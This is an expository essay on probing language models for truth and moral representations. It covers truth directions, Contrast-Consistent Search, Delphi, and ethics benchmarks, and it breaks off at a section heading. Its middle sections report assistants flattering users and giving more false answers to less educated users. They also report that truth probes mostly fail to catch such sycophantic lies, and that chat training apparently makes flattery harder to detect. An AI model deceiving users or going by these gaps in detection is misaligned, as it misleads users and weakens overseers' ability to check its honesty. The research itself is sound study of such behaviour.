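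Bangachev and colleagues explain what trained models share by proposing that each object has a few attributes, and that a network represents the object roughly as the sum of the directions for those attributes. A lemon, for example, might be yellow, sour and a fruit. Two networks that register the same attributes will both place a lime close to a lemon, but the distance may differ if they give sourness different weights. In their experiments, models represented common words more similarly than rare ones. The results fit the usual statistical rule that error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a word that is 100 times as common would have a tenth of the error. This is what one would expect if networks, like human experts, improve with practice.

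### What agreement can show about truth

Agreement is good evidence of truth when the parties could have gone wrong independently. But networks often learn from overlapping collections of text and pictures, and many have similar designs, so they may make the same mistakes. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a good deal of structure, but they reject the inference that this structure belongs to a fundamental level of reality. It could also come from the methods that turn data into activations, from the way human brains sort things, or from the conditions of life on Earth.

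Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that similar relations between activations don't settle what the activations represent. They draw on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active for dogs, and also for a horse in poor light. It might represent dogs and misrepresent the horse, or it might correctly represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light". The state's correlation with dogs and horses fits both readings. They suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses the state, much as Nanda and colleagues did when they edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

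The measures also count shared mistakes as agreement. Two networks that both mistake the horse for a dog will look more alike than two of which only one does. Similarly, Usama and Chang found that CKA averaged 0.959 when both models in a pair answered wrongly and 0.897 when both were right. On mathematics problems alone, models agreed more on the easy ones, perhaps because there are fewer ways to get arithmetic right. Even complete agreement can be based on appearance rather than fact. Asked to pick the odd one out of a whale, a shark and a cow, people and networks might all pick the cow, although whales are more closely related to cows than to sharks.

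Agreement between a vision model and a language model largely disappears when researchers shuffle the captions, so pictures and captions must contain a common pattern. The most plausible reason is that they depict the same objects, which really do share features and occur together. The case for a pattern in the world is stronger when one side of the comparison comes from measurement instead of human description. Ramidi and Scharp cite work by Kumar and colleagues, in which a program used only the chemical properties of molecules to predict the words people use for their smells. It scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A molecule's chemistry doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it, whereas models that agree about ethics may all have learned from the same human opinions.

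## The search for a direction that marks truth

Researchers have looked inside individual models for a representation of what the model treats as true. A model's output is a poor guide to this. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and that one trained on people's ratings may make errors the raters can't detect. Models also adapt their answers to the user. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an experiment in which assistants gave more false answers when the prompt included a less educated user's biography.

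In such cases, the right answer may still be present in the model's activations. If a direction separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones, researchers call it a truth direction. Someone who found one could use it to test whether a model was misleading them, and perhaps to get answers to questions that nobody can yet answer reliably.

### Finding the direction with labelled facts

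Marks and Tegmark studied three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They used statements so simple that the models had very likely learned which were true, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". To find the relevant activations, they prompted a model to label a statement as true or false, then copied activations from a run on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" into a run on "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The activations that pushed the answer towards "TRUE" were at the city's name, just before the answer, and at the end of the statement and its full stop, where the model apparently stored information about the whole sentence.

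They computed a direction *θ* from the activations at that point in the text by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

These probes might have detected probable text instead of true text, since "Paris is in France" is both. Negation separates the two, because after "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model ranked "France" as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of such sentences, so probability can't account for the truth probes' success.

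Marks and Tegmark then added *θ* to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answers moved. Let *D* be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). The effect is

(*D*_edited − *D*_false) / (*D*_true − *D*_false).

In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 when added to false statements about Spanish words. If *D* is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, an effect of this size raises the false statements to 0.56, which closes 1.36 of the 1.6 gap. Subtracting the direction from true statements had an effect of 0.97. A direction fitted as an ordinary linear probe on the same data had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52 respectively, though the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

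These results are strong evidence that the model uses something closely related to truth, but they don't quite isolate truth itself. A direction computed from likely and unlikely text also had an effect of 0.70 on false statements. Probability and truth were almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish test set, so making a statement seem more probable may have been enough to change the label. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using only uncontroversial statements.

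### How predicting text could produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way a truth direction could arise. The researchers trained a very small network on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. For example, a passage that has placed Paris in Germany is more likely to misplace the next city too. A network can therefore predict the text better if it tracks whether the passage so far is true. Their network first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones.

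On this account, a "fact" is whatever the network has memorised from its training text. If that text repeats a mistake as regularly as a true statement, the direction should mark the mistake as true.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Marks and Tegmark's main method needs labels, so researchers can't apply it directly to questions whose answers nobody knows. Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels by using Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which relies on the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false.

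They turn each question into two texts, such as *x*⁺, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and *x*⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". They record the model's activations for both. One obvious difference is that the first text ends in "Yes" and the second in "No". To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and do the same for "No". They then fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability *p* of being true, choosing its weights to minimise the average of

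[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything:

| *p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

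The pair (0.1, 0.9) also has a loss of 0.01, so a probe that gets every answer backwards does as well as one that gets every answer right. In their tests, Burns and colleagues took whichever reading was more accurate, which requires labels. They suggest that conjunctions could show which side is false without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them is false, so "both are true" must also be false. The false side is therefore the one where the probe puts such conjunctions.

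Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt for one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations seem to have carried some correct answers that its output did not give. However, the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than imitation of the mistakes, because the researchers found similar behaviour when the earlier questions had correct answers.

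### What else satisfies the constraint

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is far from the only thing that satisfies this loss. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "z". Whenever it does, let the probe give *x*⁺ a probability of 1 and *x*⁻ a probability of 0, and otherwise the reverse. The loss is then

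[1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0

for every question. A perfect truth probe can do no better.

The proof establishes that such a probe is possible, but CCS might never find it. A linear probe can't combine the letter "z" with the answer "Yes" unless the model's activations already contain some combination of the two. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model from DeepMind. They gave it film reviews, each followed by the claim that the review was positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end. CCS normally identified whether a review was positive. With the extra words, its accuracy fell to chance, and many of the probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

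In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the model had to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt explained that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Almost half the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies and did well on other topics. A researcher who didn't know about Alice could easily have mistaken such a probe for a truth detector that happened to fail on companies.

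The experiments have limits, some of which Farquhar and colleagues point out. The probe in the second experiment may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, not what she believed. Her opinion also had less effect on a model trained to follow instructions, and the researchers had to repeat it several times to get a clear effect. But the objection requires only that CCS can find some feature other than truth.

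The consistency requirement may not explain CCS's original success. Burns and colleagues also tried a method without this requirement, which finds the direction along which the differences between *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ vary most. It scored 70.1%, barely less than CCS. Both methods apparently work only when truth is the most prominent difference left between the two texts.

### Replies to the objection

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a way to remove distracting features. It notes that CCS assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No". The proposed method sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each one separately. If the "Banana" prompts form one cluster and the "Shed" prompts another, subtracting each cluster's average removes much of what distinguishes the two groups. This should help with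 irrelevant words, but it offers no general way to tell what the model knows from what it represents a character as believing.

Another reply is to add more logical constraints, such as the rules for "and" and "or". Farquhar and colleagues doubt this is enough, because a character's beliefs can satisfy those rules too. Burns has argued that a model probably contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, because predicting text from the internet requires a model to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Nobody has counted them, but even if there were only three, researchers would need evidence besides consistency to choose between them.

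### Levinstein and Herrmann's objections

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised related problems in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). In their experiments, the probes failed simple tests. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes with labels to separate true statements from false ones, but these probes failed when Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to the statements. CCS sometimes found features uncorrelated with truth.

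Their conceptual objection is that a probe's success on a set of statements can't show which property it has found. "The Earth orbits the Sun" is true, commonly believed and easy to verify, and a probe that tracks any of these properties will classify it correctly. The objection applies to labelled probes as well as to CCS, although labels at least allow researchers to test statements that have some of these properties but not others.

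In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose conditions that an internal state should meet to be called a belief. It should be accurate about things the model is in a position to know, coherent across related statements, and uniform across topics, and the model should use it to produce its output. CCS tests only a small part of the coherence condition.

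Whether language models have beliefs at all is also disputed. Two studies examine models' answers rather than what beliefs are made of. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attributes a belief to a model when its answers to related questions are consistent, and finds that larger models pass this test more often. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infers a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and uses it to predict responses to new prompts. The predictions generally work better for more capable models. These results make it reasonable to speak of what a model believes, at least as a way of predicting its responses. But such beliefs can be false, so even a perfect reading of them would include the model's errors.

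### Why probes fail on negation

More recent work explains some of the failures. In 2024 Bürger and colleagues proposed that models represent the truth of a statement along two directions, of which only one works for negated statements as well. Their idea amounts to

*h* ≈ *τg* + *τsa*,

where *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *s* is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction *g* marks truth in general. The direction *a* marks it correctly for ordinary statements and backwards for negated ones. A feature for "these two things go together" would behave like *a*, since Paris and France go together whether or not the sentence contains "not".

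Suppose *g* and *a* are at right angles and a researcher trains a probe only on ordinary statements, using the difference between the averages. The probe's direction is *g* + *a*, and its reading of a new statement is

*τ*(‖*g*‖² + *s*‖*a*‖²).

How a probe trained on ordinary statements ranks negated ones depends on whether *a* or *g* is longer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the longer direction changes across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, *a* explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and *g* about 10%. As this predicts, the probes ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, *a* and *g* each explained about 33%. In the middle layers *g* explained more than *a*, and the same kind of probe worked on negated statements.

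Model size has a similar effect. In Marks and Tegmark's smallest model, statements about numbers clustered by superficial features, such as containing the word "eighty". In the next model, the direction from false statements to true ones was opposite for statements with "larger" and statements with "smaller". The two directions were the same only in the largest model.

Poulis and colleagues also tested harder statements. Probes could detect truth early in the network for "The city of Paris is in France", but only later for sums and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Probes also transferred less well as statements required more steps, perhaps partly because the model had not worked out the answer and so there was no truth signal to find. According to Poulis and colleagues, the probes in *Probing the Geometry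 of Truth* (2025) similarly transferred well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to broad question-answering tests.

### From facts to fiction and flattery

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of statement, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and descriptions of right or wrong actions. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This transfer makes "truth" a doubtful name for what the probes detect. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is correct only within a story, and "I told the jury the correct information" counts as true in this dataset because people generally approve of the action. The probes may detect something closer to what a well-informed reader would accept in context.

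The same probes mostly failed on flattery. Ying and colleagues first recorded a model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked the questions again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on the other kinds of statement scored about 0.55. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random honest answer above a random dishonest one, so 0.5 is guessing. However, a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed its estimate of the answer. In that case it wasn't lying, and a truth probe should not detect a lie.

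In a second test, Ying and colleagues used a prompt that instructed the model to pretend to be dishonest. They counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. With these labels, a probe would score near 0 if it tracked only the facts and near 1 if it tracked only the user's expectations. The actual scores were again close to 0.55, which fits neither case.

Later training seems to make flattery harder to detect. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on flattering answers in the versions of Llama 70B and 8B that had only learned to predict text, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models flatter users more, though the training could have caused both independently.

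A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work for all statements to ones that work for only one kind. The evidence for the specific directions is good, but the joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a general one. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is positive for true factual statements and zero otherwise, and the second is positive for sincere answers and zero otherwise. A probe with weights (1, 1) can then handle both tasks, even though the model has no common representation of them.

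Interventions also provide evidence against the model using a general truth direction. Pushing activations along the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, whereas pushing them along the general one made its performance slightly worse.

### What labels add to consistency

The statements "cats are mammals", "Paris is in France" and "Hanoi is in Poland" are logically independent, and there are 2³ = 8 ways to label them true or false. If every negation gets the opposite label, all eight are consistent, and adding the rules for "and" and "or" doesn't exclude any of them. Logic alone therefore can't determine which labeling matches the facts. A consistency test can reject a candidate truth direction, for example one that marks both a statement and its negation as true, but it can't identify the right direction among those that pass. Similarly, coherence alone doesn't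 determine which of several coherent sets of moral beliefs to accept.

The three statements can be marked true or false in eight ways, and labelling all three leaves only one. Using a probe on unlabelled statements also requires assuming that the same direction in the model marks truth for them. That assumption failed for negated statements in early layers and may have failed for flattery.

The most useful labels are for statements whose truth differs from what most people, or a particular speaker, believe. A probe trained on some popular misconceptions is not simply tracking popular belief if it also marks new ones as false, and it is not tracking Alice's beliefs if it remains accurate when she is wrong. These labels work like the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for human intuition, and they have the same limit, because people can provide them only where they already know the answer.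 Where everyone is mistaken, the labels will be mistaken too. A probe might still give the right answer there, but people would need other evidence, such as a new measurement or a proof, to have good reason to believe it.

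## Delphi and other models trained on moral judgements

Moral judgements can't be checked against something like a map or a calculation, as the labels for a truth probe often can, so a model trained on them learns, in the first place, what people judge to be right or wrong. The best-known model of this kind is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) described how they built it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. A later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds comparisons with newer models.

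### Training on 1.7 million judgements

Delphi started as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion weights. Researchers had already trained a version of it, called Unicorn, on common-sense questions, such as whether it is dangerous to touch a live wire. Jiang and colleagues trained Unicorn further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements by paid online workers in the United States, most of them white and educated.

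About 1.5 million of these judgements came from Social Chemistry, a dataset of rules of thumb about everyday situations. The rest came from short stories about moral and immoral choices (144,000), posts that might offend a social group (28,000) and clear-cut ethical cases (21,000). Talat, Blix and colleagues point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that many of the situations came from Reddit, especially a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly.

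Users could type an action, a claim or a question into Delphi. It answered "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news". It answered claims with yes or no, such as "no, we should" in response to "we should not pay women and men equally".

Delphi agreed with the workers on 92.8% of the judgements kept out of its training. GPT-3 agreed on 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with examples in the prompt, and GPT-4 agreed on 79.5% without examples. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since all the models are several generations old. The comparison favoured Delphi because it had been trained on the same collection that supplied the test, while GPT-4 was given no examples of where these workers drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

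Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, or about 1,700 judgements. The other 1.7 million added roughly six percentage points. The base model, which had learned from a great deal of text in which people praise and blame one another, probably already contained most of what Delphi needed.

### New combinations of circumstances

A model could score well on familiar actions by remembering that stealing is bad and helping is good. Jiang and colleagues therefore wrote 259 situations that add details to a simple action. These are some of Delphi's answers:

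| Situation | Answer | Added detail | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong | to save a child | It's okay |
| Ignoring a phone call from your parents | It's rude | who abandoned you | It's okay |
| Mowing the lawn late at night | It's rude | if you live in the middle of nowhere | It's okay |
| Skipping work | It's wrong | when you are sick | It's okay |

Delphi judged it wrong to kill a bear to please a child, and wrong to explode a nuclear bomb to save one, so it did not simply treat any mention of a child as an excuse. When a detail was added to a test situation, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction as people's. When the size of the change also had to match, agreement was 74.5%.

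Examples with several circumstances were especially useful for training Delphi. It reached 89.7% accuracy when trained on a mixture that included phrases like "speaking loudly in a library", and 87.1% when trained on a set of simple actions seven times as large. This is reasonable evidence that Delphi learned something about how circumstances combine, although its developers chose the test situations.

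### Where Delphi failed

The public soon found worse cases. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got Delphi to produce racist and sexist verdicts and to approve of genocide. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and later made users accept conditions before using it. Delphi also called it "okay" to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and judged it wrong only at $15 billion. Those two answers are consistent, but they suggest Delphi had little grasp of what the sums meant. Other verdicts depended on the choice between near-synonyms. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi judged "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable.

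Jiang and colleagues measured social bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted an error whenever Delphi disagreed with a sentence. The error rate was 1.3% across about 8,000 sentences, with errors most often involving poor and homeless people and people from regions in conflict. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the rate fell to 0.2%.

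They take the lower rate as a sign that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. But some of the original errors may not have been moral errors. "People from North Korea have the right to..." can be read as a claim about North Korean law, and that claim may be false. That reading doesn't explain the disagreements that remained after the rewording, including some about homeless people.

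Delphi's answers about customs were also patchy. It labelled a greeting kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but labelled eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

### The objection that Delphi turns opinion into ethics

Talat and colleagues argue that better accuracy would not solve the main problem. Training minimizes the same kind of loss used in next-token prediction. If 70% of workers would call an action wrong and 30% would call it okay, the loss is lowest when the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7. At best, the model has learned to predict the results of a poll of those workers.

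Talat and colleagues call this averaging and compare it with a contest in which the average of many guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. They argue that morality, unlike the weight of an ox, has no answer that anyone can check, and the prevailing view may be a prejudice. Hostility to Roma is common in much of Europe, and a model trained on a representative sample there could learn it. They add that societies change their moral views through open disagreement, as happened with slavery, whereas nobody can argue with a model's verdict or hold the model responsible for it.

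If a system displays only its most probable answer, the verdict is closer to a majority vote than an average, because the 30% who disagree have no effect on it. This makes the objection stronger, since a user who reads "it's wrong" can't tell whether nearly everyone would agree or barely half.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes the judgements of particular people and does not prescribe a "moral truth". They released the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents. They think learning from many people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own values than choosing a few principles would, though they accept that complete neutrality may be impossible. They take the method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 finding the principles behind people's judgements by studying many cases. Rawls later argued that principles should also correct judgements, and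 Jiang and colleagues agree that a model like Delphi needs such correction.

Delphi's developers tried two ways to improve its judgements. In the first, they collected questions that the public demo had got wrong, paid workers to judge them and trained Delphi again. Errors on the rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The second method breaks a question into parts. For "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", the system collects Delphi's verdicts on "mass genocide" and on "achieve a greater good", and adds rules such as "do not kill". It then looks for the overall verdict that breaks the fewest logical constraints, which in this example is negative.

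The reply works for Delphi as a scientific instrument, since predicting that most people would condemn an action doesn't condemn it. But Jiang and colleagues don't consistently treat it as one. They say that Delphi answered "incorrectly" about eating with the left hand in India, although its American workers might well have called it normal. In their test of rights, they likewise assume that everyone ought to have them, whatever the workers believe. Both are sensible standards for good judgement, but not for accurate prediction of a group's opinions.

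Talat and colleagues call discrimination against Roma unethical even where most people support it, so they too think a majority can be mistaken about ethics. This makes it harder for them to maintain that moral questions are nothing like questions with correct answers.

They also point out that the Norm Bank mixes moral judgements with other advice. Drinking soy milk when one is allergic to soy, which Delphi classified as bad, is unwise but hardly immoral. Jiang and colleagues included such cases deliberately, because some psychologists see no clear boundary between moral and social norms. As a result, the 92.8% figure does not measure agreement on moral questions alone.

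### A direction from don'ts to dos

Delphi learned moral judgements from labels. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for moral judgements in BERT, an earlier Google model that had learned only from ordinary text, mainly books and Wikipedia. They turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and recorded the list of numbers that a version of BERT produced for each question. Treating each list as a point, they used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the points varied most. A new phrase's score is its position along this direction. They rescaled the scores so that the most extreme phrase, "kill people", received −1.

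To compare BERT's scores with human judgements, Schramowski and colleagues asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no questions and used the share of "yes" answers as the human score. Many questions added context to a verb, since "kill time" is harmless and "kill" usually isn't. They ran a second survey online. They report that BERT's scores correlated strongly with people's in both surveys, and that the direction also worked for phrases with added context. BERT gave a low score to owning a gun even for self-defence, as the students did.

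The analysis used no labels, but Schramowski and colleagues had deliberately included clearly good and clearly bad verbs, so the strongest contrast unsurprisingly ran from good to bad. That contrast accounted for about 26% of the variation. With another sentence model, the first direction accounted for only 12% and the second for 8%, and no single moral direction stood out.

The direction may also measure how pleasant a phrase sounds. Love and help are pleasant and good, while killing and stealing are neither. A better test would use phrases in which pleasantness and goodness differ, such as "tell a patient that she is dying" and "charm a lonely widow out of her savings". Schramowski and colleagues used the scores to steer another model, GPT-2, away from toxic text. This shows the scores are useful, but not that BERT relies on the direction for anything.

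### Probes of larger models

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to shift its activations along directions associated with immorality, which changed how often it acted immorally in text-based games. This is better evidence than a correlation because it comes closer to a causal test, though the directions could also represent related properties, such as aggression.

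In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes had higher numbers. Larger models chose more consistently, and linear probes could predict the numbers from the activations of open models. But some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that a life in Pakistan was worth more than a life in the United States. Forced choices between short descriptions may be weak evidence of how a model would act, but the result is a useful warning that a coherent and readable set of values can still contain ones that almost nobody would defend.

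The truth probes that Ying and colleagues trained on definitions and facts also worked on descriptions of right and wrong actions, but they may have detected something more general than either truth or morality. To identify a specifically moral representation, researchers would need to find one that distinguishes wrong actions from false, unpleasant and unpopular statements, and then show that editing it changes the model's moral judgements but not its judgements of truth, pleasantness or popularity.

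### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

Delphi gives a verdict without reasons. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people's moral judgements usually begin the same way. In his account, a person who hears about an action normally has an immediate feeling of approval or disapproval, which produces the judgement. She reasons mostly afterwards, when she has to justify the judgement to others.

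In his best-known example, an adult brother and sister have sex once. They use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer as a result. Many people say at once that this was wrong and mention the risk of birth defects or emotional harm. When reminded that the story rules these out, they often keep their judgement and admit that they can't explain it.

In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt tested the order of events by hypnotising participants to feel disgust at an ordinary word, then giving them short stories with or without it. Participants judged wrongdoing more harshly when the story contained the word. Some condemned a student who had only tried to choose interesting topics for discussion, and invented suspicions about him. Their made-up reasons resemble those in Lindsey's test with the planted word "bread".

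Haidt's account is disputed. In 2015 Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many participants did not believe the siblings' affair was harmless. If so, they may have based their judgement on reasons that the interviewer had told them not to use.

Delphi resembles only the first step in Haidt's account, and nothing suggests that it has the feelings he describes there. The later steps matter because, in his view, people seldom change their minds by reflecting alone, but often do when someone else's argument or example gives them a new intuition. Talat and colleagues make a similar point about debate. Delphi could not take part in a debate, and its verdicts changed only when its developers retrained it.

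Current chatbots give reasons for their answers and can revise an answer when a user objects, but neither fact shows that the reasons produced the answer. A model trained on people's arguments will have learned how people justify a verdict, much as Claude learned to explain addition by carrying the 1, and it may change its answer because users like agreement. Researchers could test whether a stated reason affects the verdict by changing a fact the reason depends on and checking whether the verdict changes too.

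### Moral advice that people rate highly

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults compare moral evaluations by GPT-4 with evaluations written by people, without saying which was which. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When they were told afterwards that a computer had produced one of each pair, they identified it more often than chance, perhaps because it was better written.

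The people in that comparison were not experts. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. GPT-4o answered 50 dilemmas from the column, and about 900 Americans rated its advice and Appiah's. On average, they judged GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

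These ratings are good evidence that people find the model's advice impressive, but poor evidence that the advice is right, even though "correct" was one of the ratings. A rater who doesn't already know what the letter writer should do can judge only whether the advice sounds informed, fair and considerate, and if she holds a mistaken view, she will tend to mark down advice that corrects it. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings, so the study measured a quality that the model's training had directly rewarded. Appiah, by contrast, was writing for newspaper readers, who may want to be surprised or challenged.

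Kahneman and Klein's second condition, feedback on errors, is mostly missing here. A rater doesn't find out what happened to the letter writer, and even the letter writer may never know whether another choice would have been better. Researchers could learn more from ratings if they used cases with hidden factual mistakes, or asked whether raters changed their minds after hearing the best objection to the advice.

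### Whether a benchmark could measure how ethical a system is

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no test could measure how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark is a set of cases and a way of scoring the answers, and to score them, someone must know which answers are right.

LaCroix and Luccioni mainly criticise the use of moral dilemmas. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge. Most people would act in the first case but not in the second, although the two are equivalent under a theory that counts only deaths. Philosophers designed such cases to bring out conflicts between theories, so LaCroix and Luccioni think it is a mistake to mark the answers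 right or wrong. The Moral Machine experiment collected people's opinions on similar choices for self-driving cars. A car that matched those opinions would do what people on average say they want, which may not be what it ought to do.

Their argument then goes beyond dilemmas and has two parts:

1. A benchmark for ethics presupposes moral facts. Philosophers disagree about whether any exist, so researchers are not entitled to assume them. If there are none, the benchmark measures something else, such as social convention.
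2. Even if moral facts exist, a system will meet endlessly many situations in the world, and no test can include them all. Rare cases may do great harm.

The first part of the argument doesn't show that such a benchmark is impossible. If it is unsettled whether moral facts exist, it is also unsettled whether a benchmark could measure agreement with them, and LaCroix and Luccioni say they are not arguing that moral facts don't exist. But a developer who announces that a system "is ethical" has still claimed more than the test can support.

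The second part would also rule out useful tests, such as driving tests, which never include every road. If a system makes no errors on *n* cases drawn at random from those it will meet, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 cases that is 0.3%, or up to 3,000 errors in a million uses. LaCroix and Luccioni are right that this may be unacceptable when an error can kill someone. The cases in an ethics benchmark are also seldom a random sample. But these are reasons to distrust a particular score, and they apply equally to tests of medical diagnosis.

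They also apply to what LaCroix and Luccioni propose instead, which is that researchers ask how far a system is aligned with a stated set of values, and say whose values these are. This is clearer, but anyone who wants to know how far a system is aligned still has to test it on a limited number of cases.

A modest ethics benchmark seems possible because, as LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge, rival moral theories often recommend the same action for different reasons. The benchmark could use only cases where the theories agree, such as whether a system helps a user to poison a colleague out of envy. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts would deny that this measures ethics, but everyone else would have grounds to call a system worse if it failed more often. Such a test would have revealed some of Delphi's failures before the public found them. It could not rank two systems that both pass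 but disagree about the footbridge dilemma.

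## Whether ethics contains a pattern to be learned

A benchmark can include only a small share of the cases a system will meet. Trusting a network with the rest requires some reason to think that right and wrong follow a pattern, so that learning from old cases prepares it for new ones. Such regularity is Kahneman and Klein's first condition for trained intuition, applied here to ethics.

Most moral philosophers accept at least one regularity in ethics, called supervenience, which means that two actions can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, such as who was hurt or what the agent knew. But supervenience guarantees the same verdict only for cases that are alike in every non-moral respect, and no two real cases are exactly alike. A learner needs a regularity that links different cases, and philosophers disagree about whether ethics has one.

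An example from *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) helps to compare their views. Someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch. On the way, she sees a car accident and can help the victim only by breaking her promise. Most people would say she should help.

### Whether wrong actions have anything in common

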